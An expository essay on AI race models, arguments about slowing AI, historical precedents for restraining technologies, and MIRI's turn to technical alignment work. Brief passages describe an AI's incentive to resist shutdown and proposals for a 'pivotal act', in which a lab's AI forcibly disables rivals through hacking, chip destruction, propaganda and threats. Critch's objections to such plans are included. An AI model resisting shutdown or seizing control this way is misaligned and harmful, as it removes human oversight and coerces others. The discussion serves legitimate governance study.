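Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled the expected race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published the paper. MIRI announced that Carl Shulman had contributed to it while a research fellow there.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

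Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se to it, so its expected payoff rises by εse/µ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en), and no team then gains by changing its choice.

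Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability, x, and the case in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities. In the latter, Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the next most capable team.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, small µ | Chance of disaster, larger µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
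| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), for µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) |

Putting numbers into these formulas shows how much each factor matters. With µ = 2, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's capability |
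|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes a disaster more likely, unless the risk is already zero. More teams usually do too, except when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At µ = 10 and e = 1, for example, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

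The three researchers were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk. In their model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions, while a team that knows nothing has no particular reason to think the race is close. The risk is usually highest when every team's capability is public, but not if µ and e are both low. For example, with two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

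The model explains why well-meaning teams might take risks that none of them wants, but it leaves out two important possibilities. One is that a team might decide not to build. The other is that a team might not know how to make its AI safe. In the model, any team can make its AI perfectly safe if it accepts the delay, but Yudkowsky doubted that most teams would know how. Commenters on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the paper, suggested that precautions might help a team build something that works, and that the model should include a government regulator.

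Armstrong and colleagues thought people could reduce enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and could reduce the number of teams by merging some. They also suggested agreements to move away from the equilibrium when the race was especially dangerous.

### Is it a race at all?

The option of not building AI is central to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) by Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. Grace thought people around her had called the situation an arms race without checking whether it has the incentives of one. She compared three games in which two players each choose whether to build.

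A player who builds loses 1. If only one player builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 from the other. In a disaster, each player loses 10. If nobody builds, neither player gains or loses anything. The table lists the first player's average result, then the second's.

| Choices | Certain survival | 50% chance of disaster | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
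| Only the first builds | 9, −10 | −1, −10 | −11, −10 |
| Only the second builds | −10, 9 | −10, −1 | −10, −11 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −6, −6 | −11, −11 |

If survival is certain, this is an ordinary arms race with the incentives of the prisoner's dilemma, so both sides build and each loses 1. If disaster is certain, building is always the worse choice, whatever a rival does. Grace concluded that anyone who regards misaligned AI as near-certain death has nothing to gain by racing.

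At 50%, each player does best by matching the other. If the rival holds back, a player gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building. If the rival builds, a player gets −10 by holding back and −6 by building. The players have the same problem as the users of Craigslist. Either restraint or a race would last if both players expected it.

Grace worked out only these three cases, but her payoffs also show whether building is better for any probability of disaster, p. A player who builds alone gets 9 − 20p on average, which beats the 0 from not building if p is below 0.45. If the rival builds, a player who also builds gets −1 − 10p on average, which beats the −10 from not building if p is below 0.9. So building is better whatever the rival does when p is below 0.45, better only if the rival builds when p is between 0.45 and 0.9, and never better when p is above 0.9.

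When p is between 0.45 and 0.9, the better choice depends on q, the player's estimate of the chance that the other player will build. Building gains an average of 9 − 20p + 10pq more than holding back, so it is the better choice if q is greater than (20p − 9)/(10p). That threshold is 20% at p = 0.5, 50% at p = 0.6 and 80% at p = 0.75.

Distrust can cause a race between players who would both prefer to avoid one. Suppose each puts the risk of disaster at 50% and the chance that the other will build at 25%. Building then loses 2.25 on average and holding back loses 2.5, so both build, and each ends up with −6 instead of the 0 it would have had if both had held back. Afterwards both will think their suspicion was justified. If they had held the same values but put the other's chance of building at 10%, both would have held back and found their trust justified.

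As Grace pointed out, the payoffs are invented, and the thresholds are only as reliable as the payoffs. She reported that the median machine learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction. In her simple game, that risk is well within the range that produces an arms race. But human extinction is surely more than ten times as bad as the cost of building an AI. If each player loses 1,000 in a disaster instead of 10, then at p = 0.1 a player who builds alone loses 92 on average, and a player should build only if at least 92% sure that the other will. So a modest risk can be enough for mutual restraint if the players care enough about the disaster.

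### Safety work when the other side is racing

Grace's friends disagreed with the conclusion she drew from the simple games. They argued that if the other side is going to build AI anyway, and our side would use the resulting power even slightly better, then racing is worth it even for a small chance of surviving, because the whole future depends on who wins. Grace suggested that safety research might be a better use of the effort, since a rival can benefit from it too. Her friends replied that the rival might ignore the research, and might also permanently impose worse values.

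She built a spreadsheet model to check. In it, two players each divide their effort between safety and capabilities. More work on capabilities gives a player a better chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of what human minds can. Part of each player's safety work also protects the other.

One of her examples looks like an obvious case for racing. AI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with a mediocre future. The opponent works only on capabilities. Even with a safe AI, the opponent has a 5% chance of bringing about a mildly bad future, while our side would reliably choose the best one. If our side races too, it has a 50% chance of winning. If it works only on safety, it is certain to lose, but half of its safety work carries over to the opponent.

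In Grace's model, the best choice is to work only on safety. By a rough calculation, if half of the safety work carries over and this halves the danger, the chance of a bad outcome from unsafe AI falls from 14% to about 7%. Racing would lower the risk by about 2.5 percentage points, because it would avoid the opponent's 5% chance of spoiling a good future only in the half of cases where our side won. If the opponent ignores the research, the same calculation supports her friends, because racing is better than working only on safety once less than about 18% of the safety work carries over.

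Grace argued that the right choice depends on numbers nobody knows, and that the people who took a race for granted had not done the calculation, though she did not claim that these models were good.

### Coordination without an agreement

Grace also argued that people often behave alike without signing anything. She objected that people around her pictured coordination as a treaty that every country would sign and always have an incentive to break.

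If AI is dangerous enough that building it would harm the builder, then spreading accurate information could achieve much of what a treaty would. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost everyone can see that it would be bad for them. Custom can also restrain people without a treaty. Many people find Victorian clothes more attractive than modern ones but don't wear them in the street because it would look odd. Some rules about acceptable speech last because people fear criticism for breaking them, or for failing to criticise others who do. A norm of this kind can survive even if only a small group agrees with the reason for it.

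Governments that each fear losing power to machines could likewise pass similar laws without negotiating. Grace thought this had already happened with human cloning, which few countries pursue even though, as far as she knew, they had not explicitly agreed to avoid it.

Grace also thought many people in the field had treated foreign rivals as if nobody could talk to them. If only the fear that China would carry on kept the United States from restricting AI, China would be well placed to propose that both slow down, because it could expect the Americans to accept. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had replied, in much the same way Americans do.

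Grace's examples help most where the danger is obvious to the person taking the risk. Anyone who tries sand learns quickly and harms only themselves. An AI developer may see years of profit before any disaster, and one developer that ignores the custom could harm everyone. Grace acknowledged that irrational people and people with unusual values would still be a problem, but information and custom could leave far fewer of them for a law or treaty to deal with.

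### Why a pessimist might still expect a race

If developers disagree about the danger, a confident one can start a race that a more worried one joins. Suppose that in Grace's simple game one laboratory puts the risk at 30% and its rival puts it at 60%. The first will build whatever the rival does. The rival would hold back if it thought the first was less than 50% likely to build, but it can see that the first will build, so it builds too.

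Yudkowsky expected such developers to exist. In a 2022 passage that Grace quoted in a note, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In another passage, he expected five more developers to be capable of this within two years of the first. Having more rivals makes it harder to trust that none of them will build. If a player has five rivals and thinks each has an independent 5% chance of building, the chance that at least one will build is about 23%, which is above the 20% threshold at p = 0.5. Grace answered that Yudkowsky was assuming a world full of groups that either wanted to destroy it or were badly mistaken, and that even a few years' delay would give researchers time to work and public opinion time to change.

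The players may also value winning differently. In Grace's game, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, which corresponds to an enmity of 1 in *Racing to the Precipice*. If the winner takes only 5 from the loser, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of 27% instead of 45%, and joining a rival's race at 80% instead of 90%. Grace doubted that foreign values would be much worse than domestic ones once a superintelligence could help. A government that sees its rival as a mortal enemy will not accept that view, and may race at risks a friendlier government would refuse.

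Finally, the players may be unable to observe each other, and promises alone do not solve this. At a 50% risk, a player who secretly intends to build gets −1 if the other holds back and −6 if the other builds, so dishonest players have a reason to promise restraint too. A promise therefore reveals little about whether the player making it is honest. Inspections of a rival's computers, for example, would provide better evidence. But they could also reveal how close the rival is to finishing, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowledge usually makes the leading team take more risks. However, Armstrong and colleagues also noted that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder for the teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

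## What did they conclude from governments' handling of earlier dangers?

A model of a race can explain why governments might fail to agree, but finding out how often they fail requires historical evidence. MIRI began a small study of such evidence in 2013. In 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic gave its staff a much more vivid example to use in their arguments.

### The 2013 search for precedents

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, asked in the LessWrong post *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013) whether the leaders of governments and companies would handle the creation of AI well without the special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought necessary. He worried because otherwise intelligent people said unreasonable things about AI safety, many people who had believed AI was close had not taken safety very seriously, and leaders had mishandled the 2008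 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. He also worried that AI might arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare.

Muehlhauser also argued for hope, taking the basic structure of his argument from Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*. He reasoned that progress in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly been smooth, so leaders would probably see advanced AI coming. They would then probably act, as they had against asteroids and climate change, especially since AI threatened them personally. Their measures would probably be good enough, because leaders could identify the best experts by simple signs such as Nobel prizes, and early AIs could help make later ones safe.

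Muehlhauser was still pessimistic. He thought leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning and would probably take insufficient precautions against AI. He also put the chance of no visible warning at more than 10%. If he meant only slightly more than 10%, he thought leaders would probably get a warning, and he was pessimistic mainly about how they would respond. In *Elites and AI*, posted on 15 June 2013, he answered his own question with "probably not".

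MIRI asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look at how policy-makers had handled earlier dangers, and published the first results in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013). Muehlhauser and Sinick chose six features that a useful precedent would share with the invention of AGI. The table compares two of their cases on each feature.

| Feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
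|---|---|---|
| The threat may come at a somewhat unpredictable time | Similar, though financial crises recur | Different: the disease was thousands of years old |
| The world has very little experience of it | Partly similar: new in scale, but not in kind | Partly similar: some countries had already eliminated it at home |
| A good outcome may need difficult global coordination | Partly similar: the problem was mainly national | Similar in difficulty, but otherwise a different sort of problem |
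| Preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance | Sinick could not tell | People had done most of the work before the campaign began |
| Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve it | Their reputations were at risk, but rarely their lives | Countries without smallpox could save money on vaccination |
| The outcome is a global disaster or a global benefit | Smaller than AI risk, but closer to it than the other risks | About 2 million people a year were dying by 1966 |

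Sinick and Muehlhauser set climate change aside because its worst effects would fall on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers had much less personal reason to prevent it. They excluded solar storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, because the expected losses were too small. Even the highest estimate, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion.

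Sinick called the decisions that led to the financial crisis "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would handle AI well. The crisis hurt most businesses and workers, and apparently many people in power, yet they neither recognised the problem nor prevented it. Senior officials such as Lawrence Summers had ignored the regulator Brooksley Born when she warned about excessive borrowing. No existing agency was responsible for other risks, so each official could leave them to somebody else. Sinick thought the handling of AI might suffer from the same overconfidence and gaps in responsibility. A LessWrong reader added that in both cases people were getting rich from a boom, and the technical experts who might have reduced the risk had gone to work on making money instead.

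This evidence was weak. Sinick had based his account of the financial crisis on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and his account of the ozone layer on the first 100 pages of another. MIRI described some of the work as "very shallow" and drew no confident conclusions. The crisis is also better evidence of how well governments foresee disasters than of how well they respond to them. Governments failed to prevent the crash, but afterwards they rescued banks and passed new financial rules. That record is moderately encouraging, but only if people survive the first AI disaster.

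Sinick's remarks on the Cuban missile crisis bear more directly on extinction. American and Soviet leaders had strong personal reasons to avoid a nuclear war in 1962, but he thought they still made many poor decisions. Even if the chance of all-out war was only about 1%, he counted their conduct as evidence against leaders handling AI well. He warned readers not to take this guess too seriously.

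MIRI never expanded the study into the larger project it had considered. From September 2013 Muehlhauser listened to dozens of audiobooks on subjects such as nuclear accidents, spies and banks, and posted extracts about how powerful people make decisions. He said he was collecting material without analysing it. Such a collection can illustrate many kinds of failure, but it can't be used to estimate how common failure is.

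### Why COVID-19 hardened the distrust

In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent laboratories a coronavirus test with a faulty component. Until the end of that month, federal rules kept most laboratories from using their own tests without prior approval. American officials told the public not to buy masks, then recommended face coverings in April. Some LessWrong writers had been urging readers to prepare while many Western governments were still playing down the danger. Afterward, these writers trusted their own judgment more and the officials' less.

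Rationalists also objected to how governments handled vaccines. Researchers can test a vaccine quickly in a human challenge trial, in which they deliberately infect volunteers, but no country approved one for COVID-19 until Britain did in February 2021. In March 2021 several European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over rare blood clots while COVID-19 was killing thousands of Europeans a week. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who wrote a long post on the pandemic almost every week, often repeated "FDA Delenda Est", Latin for "the FDA must be destroyed". The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, approves medicines and medical tests in the United States. His complaint resembled the public choice economists' point about regulators' incentives.

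These examples show poor judgment under pressure, but the rationalists who drew lessons for AI put more weight on what governments did not do afterwards. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and some of it makes a pathogen more contagious or deadly. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) describes a 2018 proposal by the virologist Troy Sutton. He had found that the bird flu virus H7N9 could sometimes pass between ferrets in neighbouring cages and pick up mutations on the way, and he proposed to put those mutations into the virus and see how well it then infected ferrets. Supporters hope such work will show which viruses could cause a pandemic, while critics fear that a laboratory accident will start one.

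According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021), the US government paused funding in 2014 for some of these experiments on influenza and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017 and required a review of risks and benefits instead. The funding continued after a pandemic that some scientists thought might have started in a laboratory.

In a debate about AI published in late 2021, Yudkowsky used the pandemic as an example of general government failure. His opponent looked for a narrower explanation of the failure, under which governments might still do better with AI. Yudkowsky accused him of searching for a description of the massive failure that would make success look likely next time.

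Nate Soares, who later succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI, made the argument at length in *warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). A warning shot is a disaster that shows people a danger while they still have time to respond. In early 2021 Soares had advised effective altruists to do all they could to get governments to handle biological risks sensibly, as practice for AI. He thought banning gain-of-function research should be far easier than limiting AI, because the research had few supporters beyond some scientists who found it interesting and thought it might help, whereas companies stood to make enormous profits from AI. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Yet by his account a "valiant effort" had achieved approximately nothing, so he did not expect an AI disaster to bring a competent response either.

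Soares considered two replies. The first was that AI might need only small and imprecise government measures, a view he said he did not really understand. The second was that effective altruists might have been too new to pandemic policy, and that sensible advisers would have more influence once they were senior. He had some sympathy for this reply, though he doubted that such advisers have much effect. He wrote that anyone who relied on it had to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

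### How much does the pandemic prove?

Soares's readers questioned how hard anybody had tried to pressure governments. Under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, one reader asked whether anyone was working on a campaign and was told that nobody seemed to be doing so very seriously. A British group called the Pandemic Prevention Network was mentioned, but according to its website in October 2022, its operations were on hold. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy added that far more people at effective altruist conferences worked on AI policy than on biological risks, and that few of those working on biological risks were trying to stop gain-of-function research. If these commenters were right, the years after the pandemic are evidence of what governments do under little outside pressure, and much weaker evidence of what a determined campaign could achieve.

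A ban on gain-of-function research is also hard to write. Evans and Muldoon (2021) point out that researchers gave the MERS virus a new ability when they bred a strain that infects mice, which they did to study the human disease. They note that gain-of-function experiments range from harmless work on the gut bacterium *E. coli* to work on viruses that could cause a pandemic. Legislators would have to separate the dangerous experiments from the useful ones, and many virologists would fight over where to draw the line. A law on AI might be easier to write, if it can use the amount of computation as a rough measure of danger.

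Governments' responses depend on who gets blamed, too. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the United States left its own laboratories alone because COVID-19 had not come from them. It predicts that if the media could blame an AI laboratory at a big technology company for millions of deaths, politicians would come close to shutting down AI research, even if they also did many counterproductive things. The prediction is plausible for an accident with an obvious culprit, but less reassuring about a disaster in which nobody can tell whether the AI, its user or its maker was at fault.

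Some governments handled Covid-19 well. Taiwan, New Zealand, Australia and Vietnam contained it early, which suggests that ordinary states could respond sensibly. The vaccines are stronger evidence against general incompetence. The US government committed more than $10 billion to developing and manufacturing them, and paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. But officials achieved this by paying companies to do something they already wanted to do. Limiting AI would take a different skill, because officials would have to make companies stop doing something profitable.

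The facts behind Soares's main example have also changed since he wrote. Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025) reports that President Trump issued an order in May 2025 that heavily restricted gain-of-function research. His administration had blamed a Chinese laboratory for the pandemic, which fits the idea that restrictions follow blame. The order weakens the claim that governments learn nothing from a warning shot. But it came five years after the pandemic began and applied to only one country, so someone who expects a hard takeoff could still regard it as a failure.

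Another objection is that a warning shot might work without governments. One of Soares's commenters expected it to convince AI companies that the danger was real, which would lead them to do more alignment research and adopt specific precautions. This could help where companies already know what precautions to take, but it would do little about a company that remains unconvinced.

### Technologies that people held back

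Soares's critics asked for cases other than the pandemic. Grace listed valuable technologies whose development or use people had slowed over concerns about safety or ethics. They included nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), the development of recreational drugs, and early work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Biologists voluntarily halted some of the recombinant DNA work, then agreed on rules for it at the Asilomar conference in California in 1975.

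Grace also doubted that profit and usefulness drive technology forward as strongly as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. If researchers left penicillin undeveloped for eleven years when nobody was trying to block their work, AI developers might be easier to slow than people would expect from their profits. The comparison is weaker now that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, because few people in 1928 saw how valuable penicillin was.

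AI Impacts later studied three "resisted technological temptations" in more detail: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, compared military AI with nuclear weapons in a 2019 article. He argued that established norms can slow a weapon's spread and that organised groups of experts can get arms control started.

One of Soares's commenters recalled that Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had looked into past bans and concluded that they are easy to impose when few people want the thing being banned. The examples were chemical weapons, which are not very effective in modern war, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which had good substitutes, and human cloning. By that rule, AI would be hard to ban, since many people want it and nothing else does the same job. Three of the best-known precedents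 show what else made restraint work or fail.

**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. A few large companies made most CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, began supporting international limits in 1986. Governments agreed on the first cuts in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later turned them into a phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has now joined. Rich countries help poorer ones pay for substitutes, and members restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a country gains little by staying out.

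Governments report their own production of these gases, which leaves room for cheating, but scientists can check by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 such measurements showed that someone was again making CFC-11, a banned chemical. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Inspectors can't detect an AI training run from air samples, so they would have to look for chips and electricity use. MIRI thought governments might have dealt with CFCs surprisingly fast, though thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty.

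The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required less of the strongest states than a halt to AI would. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them, while other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those members could use nuclear power. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats this exchange as a key part of the deal. One of Soares's commenters noted that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of these weapons and had enough power over smaller allies to insist on it. The states that would have to enforce a limit on AI are also the ones that would give up the most.

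Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They missed a secret programme in Iraq, and after it was discovered following the Gulf War of 1991, the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, only nine countries have the bomb today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have it by the 1970s. Because a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, the treaty has been a considerable success despite these failures. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, the same number of failures to control AI would be fatal.

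A treaty without inspectors can fail much more badly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for nearly two decades.

**Human cloning and germline editing.** Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that later generations can inherit. No binding worldwide treaty forbids it or human cloning, and the United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning has no legal force. Many countries passed their own bans instead, even though, as Grace noted, these techniques might make a country more competitive.

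Clinics, ethics committees and scientific colleagues do most of the checking. They failed to stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who revealed in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment seems to have upheld the norm, and his experiment harmed at most a few people, so the world could tolerate catching him afterwards. Demand for editing is also low, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead.

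None of these cases combines everything AI might require: giving up large profits, binding strong rivals equally, and tolerating almost no cheating. But they contradict the claim in Yudkowsky's early work that giving up a technology tends to require unanimity that is impossible to achieve. The ozone agreement began with about two dozen governments and the European Community, and became stronger as other countries joined.

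### If regulators slow everything, could they slow AI?

Grace's list includes the kind of regulatory delay that rationalists complain about. One of her examples is a vaccine against strep A, a common bacterium. She wrote that the FDA banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Mowshowitz sees a long delay of this kind as a reason to abolish the agency, but for someone who wants to slow AI, it is evidence that a regulator can hold back a valuable technology for decades. Human challenge trials are another example, since AI Impacts studied caution about them as a case of restraint, and the same caution angered critics of the pandemic response.

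Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2021 debate argued that strong forces in society already impeded important technologies, including nuclear power, vaccines, genetic engineering and geoengineering. He saw the pandemic as partly another example of people being very wary of new technology. He did not predict that governments would ban AI, and he accepted that rational opponents of dangerous technology would have made gain-of-function research a priority. But he thought anyone who expected no serious opposition to AI had to give reasons for expecting that.

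Others doubted that the opposition would ever come. Grace quoted the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected that attempts to slow AI through regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also feared that trying would turn AI researchers against the people working on safety. Grace considered his first point an example of a common mistake, since governments regularly slow things that create jobs and cure diseases.

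The best reply is that obstructing a technology at home differs from restraining it worldwide. A drug company can't sell its product until the FDA approves it, so officials can delay a drug by doing nothing. To prevent an AI catastrophe, officials would have to find the dangerous projects, perhaps long before any company had a product to sell, and know which ones to stop. The incentives that Mowshowitz complained about might lead them to concentrate on mistakes that voters can see, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, while riskier work continued inside the laboratories.

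Strict regulation in one country may also achieve little if the work moves abroad. If the United States delays a vaccine, Americans may eventually benefit from one developed elsewhere, but if it delays AI, another country may build the machine that Americans feared. According to Grace, Alexander shared Yudkowsky's old worry that campaigners would mostly slow the most careful developers. Someone can therefore consistently believe that regulators obstruct too much and that they would fail to stop a dangerous AI.

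But this reply supports a narrower pessimism than the one Soares drew from the pandemic. It concedes that governments can stop companies within their borders, but they might still target the wrong projects, and foreign rivals could continue. Even a badly targeted delay could be useful if most of the leading developers are in one country and alignment researchers need time. Grace suspected that people in the field tended to dismiss limited obstacles entirely, so that a rule seemed worthless if it missed one dangerous project. A three-year delay would matter far more to someone who thought the technical problem might take five years than to someone who thought it might take fifty.

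Yudkowsky and Soares now think governments can target restrictions on AI accurately enough. The website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the question *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* by pointing out that the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. They argue that limits need intrude on ordinary life no more than controls on nuclear weapons technology do, provided that governments act before better chips and algorithms make dangerous AI possible on a laptop. They also want the limits to bind governments themselves, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty never did for the five countries that already had the bomb.

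## How did these doubts steer the field towards technical work?

Someone who thinks dangerous AI is coming and politics cannot stop it might try to build a safe one first, or work out how to make an AI safe and give the method to whoever is ahead. MIRI started with the first plan and moved towards the second in the 2010s.

### From building the AI to supplying the theory

Yudkowsky's doubts about Congress help explain why he didn't start campaigning against AI once he thought it could kill everyone. He had founded SIAI to build AI before he argued against regulation, so those doubts cannot explain why he worked on AI in the first place.

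SIAI had only a handful of staff for most of the 2000s and spent much of its effort on essays and its annual conference. It sold the conference at the end of 2012, took its new name soon afterwards and concentrated on mathematics. In 2014 Soares and a colleague published a research agenda. One problem on the agenda was how to design a machine that lets people switch it off. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Simply rewarding the machine for being off does not help, since it may then try to get itself switched off. Another was that standard probability theory assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which is impossible for a real computer.

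This work didn't depend on legislators understanding it or rivals keeping their promises. A general theory would help whichever team came first, if that team was willing to use it. The work was also cheap because the mathematicians doing it didn't need large computers. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million over three years in 2017, and $7.7 million over two years in 2020.

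In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a particular reason to publish them. It worried that ideas for understanding AI might also help people build more powerful AI. This policy makes sense for an organisation that expects its rivals to race. Two years later it reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had made too little progress, and it started looking for other plans.

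### What a pivotal act has to do

Making one AI safe does not stop other people from building dangerous ones. Yudkowsky's answer was the pivotal act, a single action that would prevent anyone else from doing so. He explained why he thought it necessary in a June 2022 essay, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch quoted at length in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

Yudkowsky's usual example was to burn all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He wanted an example that would stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months after the first safe AI was built, and an open-source group from doing so a year later. Using a language model to improve public debate on Twitter would fail this test, because Facebook's researchers could ignore the debate.

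He then argued that no AI could be both weak enough to be safe without much effort and strong enough to carry out such an act. People can't stop every dangerous project using only their own abilities, because those who want to continue the projects are about as capable as those who want to stop them. They would need an AI to do something they could not have worked out themselves. An AI that powerful would be dangerous unless somebody had solved alignment, and a mistake might be fatal the first time anyone used it.

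This argument depends on a political forecast. In the transcript of their 2021 debate, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how he thought governments would respond to AI. Yudkowsky denied having a detailed forecast, but he was sceptical of hopeful predictions that seemed to come from a world that had responded completely differently to COVID-19. He also agreed that he did not expect the United States and China to cooperate deeply on AI before it had caused any disasters, and said such cooperation sounded like "something that has never happened".

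Yudkowsky doubted that politics was the most productive subject for the debate. But he thought it might explain some of the two men's technical disagreements, because they disagreed about what an AI would have to do for the world to survive. If governments were willing to enforce limits, a fairly modest AI that helped their inspectors might be enough. If they were not, the AI would have to enforce the limits against their wishes, and it would need to be far more powerful. Pessimism about politics therefore made the technical problem harder as well as more urgent.

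A treaty works only while its members choose to keep it, but a pivotal act would work even if rivals were dishonest or doubted that AI is dangerous, because they could no longer build it. It would count as a local strategy in Yudkowsky's earlier classification, since one capable group could do it alone. That group would need extraordinary confidence in its machine, and everybody else would have to live with the result without having agreed to it.

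### Critch's objections

Critch had once worked at MIRI, but he thought that planning a pivotal act was itself dangerous. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), he wrote that dozens of people had given him the same argument for one, and that he had met at least a dozen who seriously said that the first laboratory with a safe AI should shut down all the others by force. By force he meant methods such as hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, using AI to run media campaigns against them, and threatening them until they stopped.

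The argument began with two claims that Critch broadly accepted. AI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully, and if the first group to build safe AI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build unsafe AI. But he rejected the conclusion that the first group should use its AI to destroy the others' hardware. He argued that before a company builds AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential people who had not thought them possible. Those people could then help to regulate AI. He wanted to change "the group allows" in the second claim to "the world allows".

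He also thought that such a plan would harm a company years before the company could carry it out. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and outsiders would be reluctant to work with them. As the company grew, its staff would start to suspect each other of disloyalty. If they built a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor could stop them.

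Staff who left would also tell others about the plan. People at rival companies would then fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would hurry to finish first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such enmity makes a disaster more likely.

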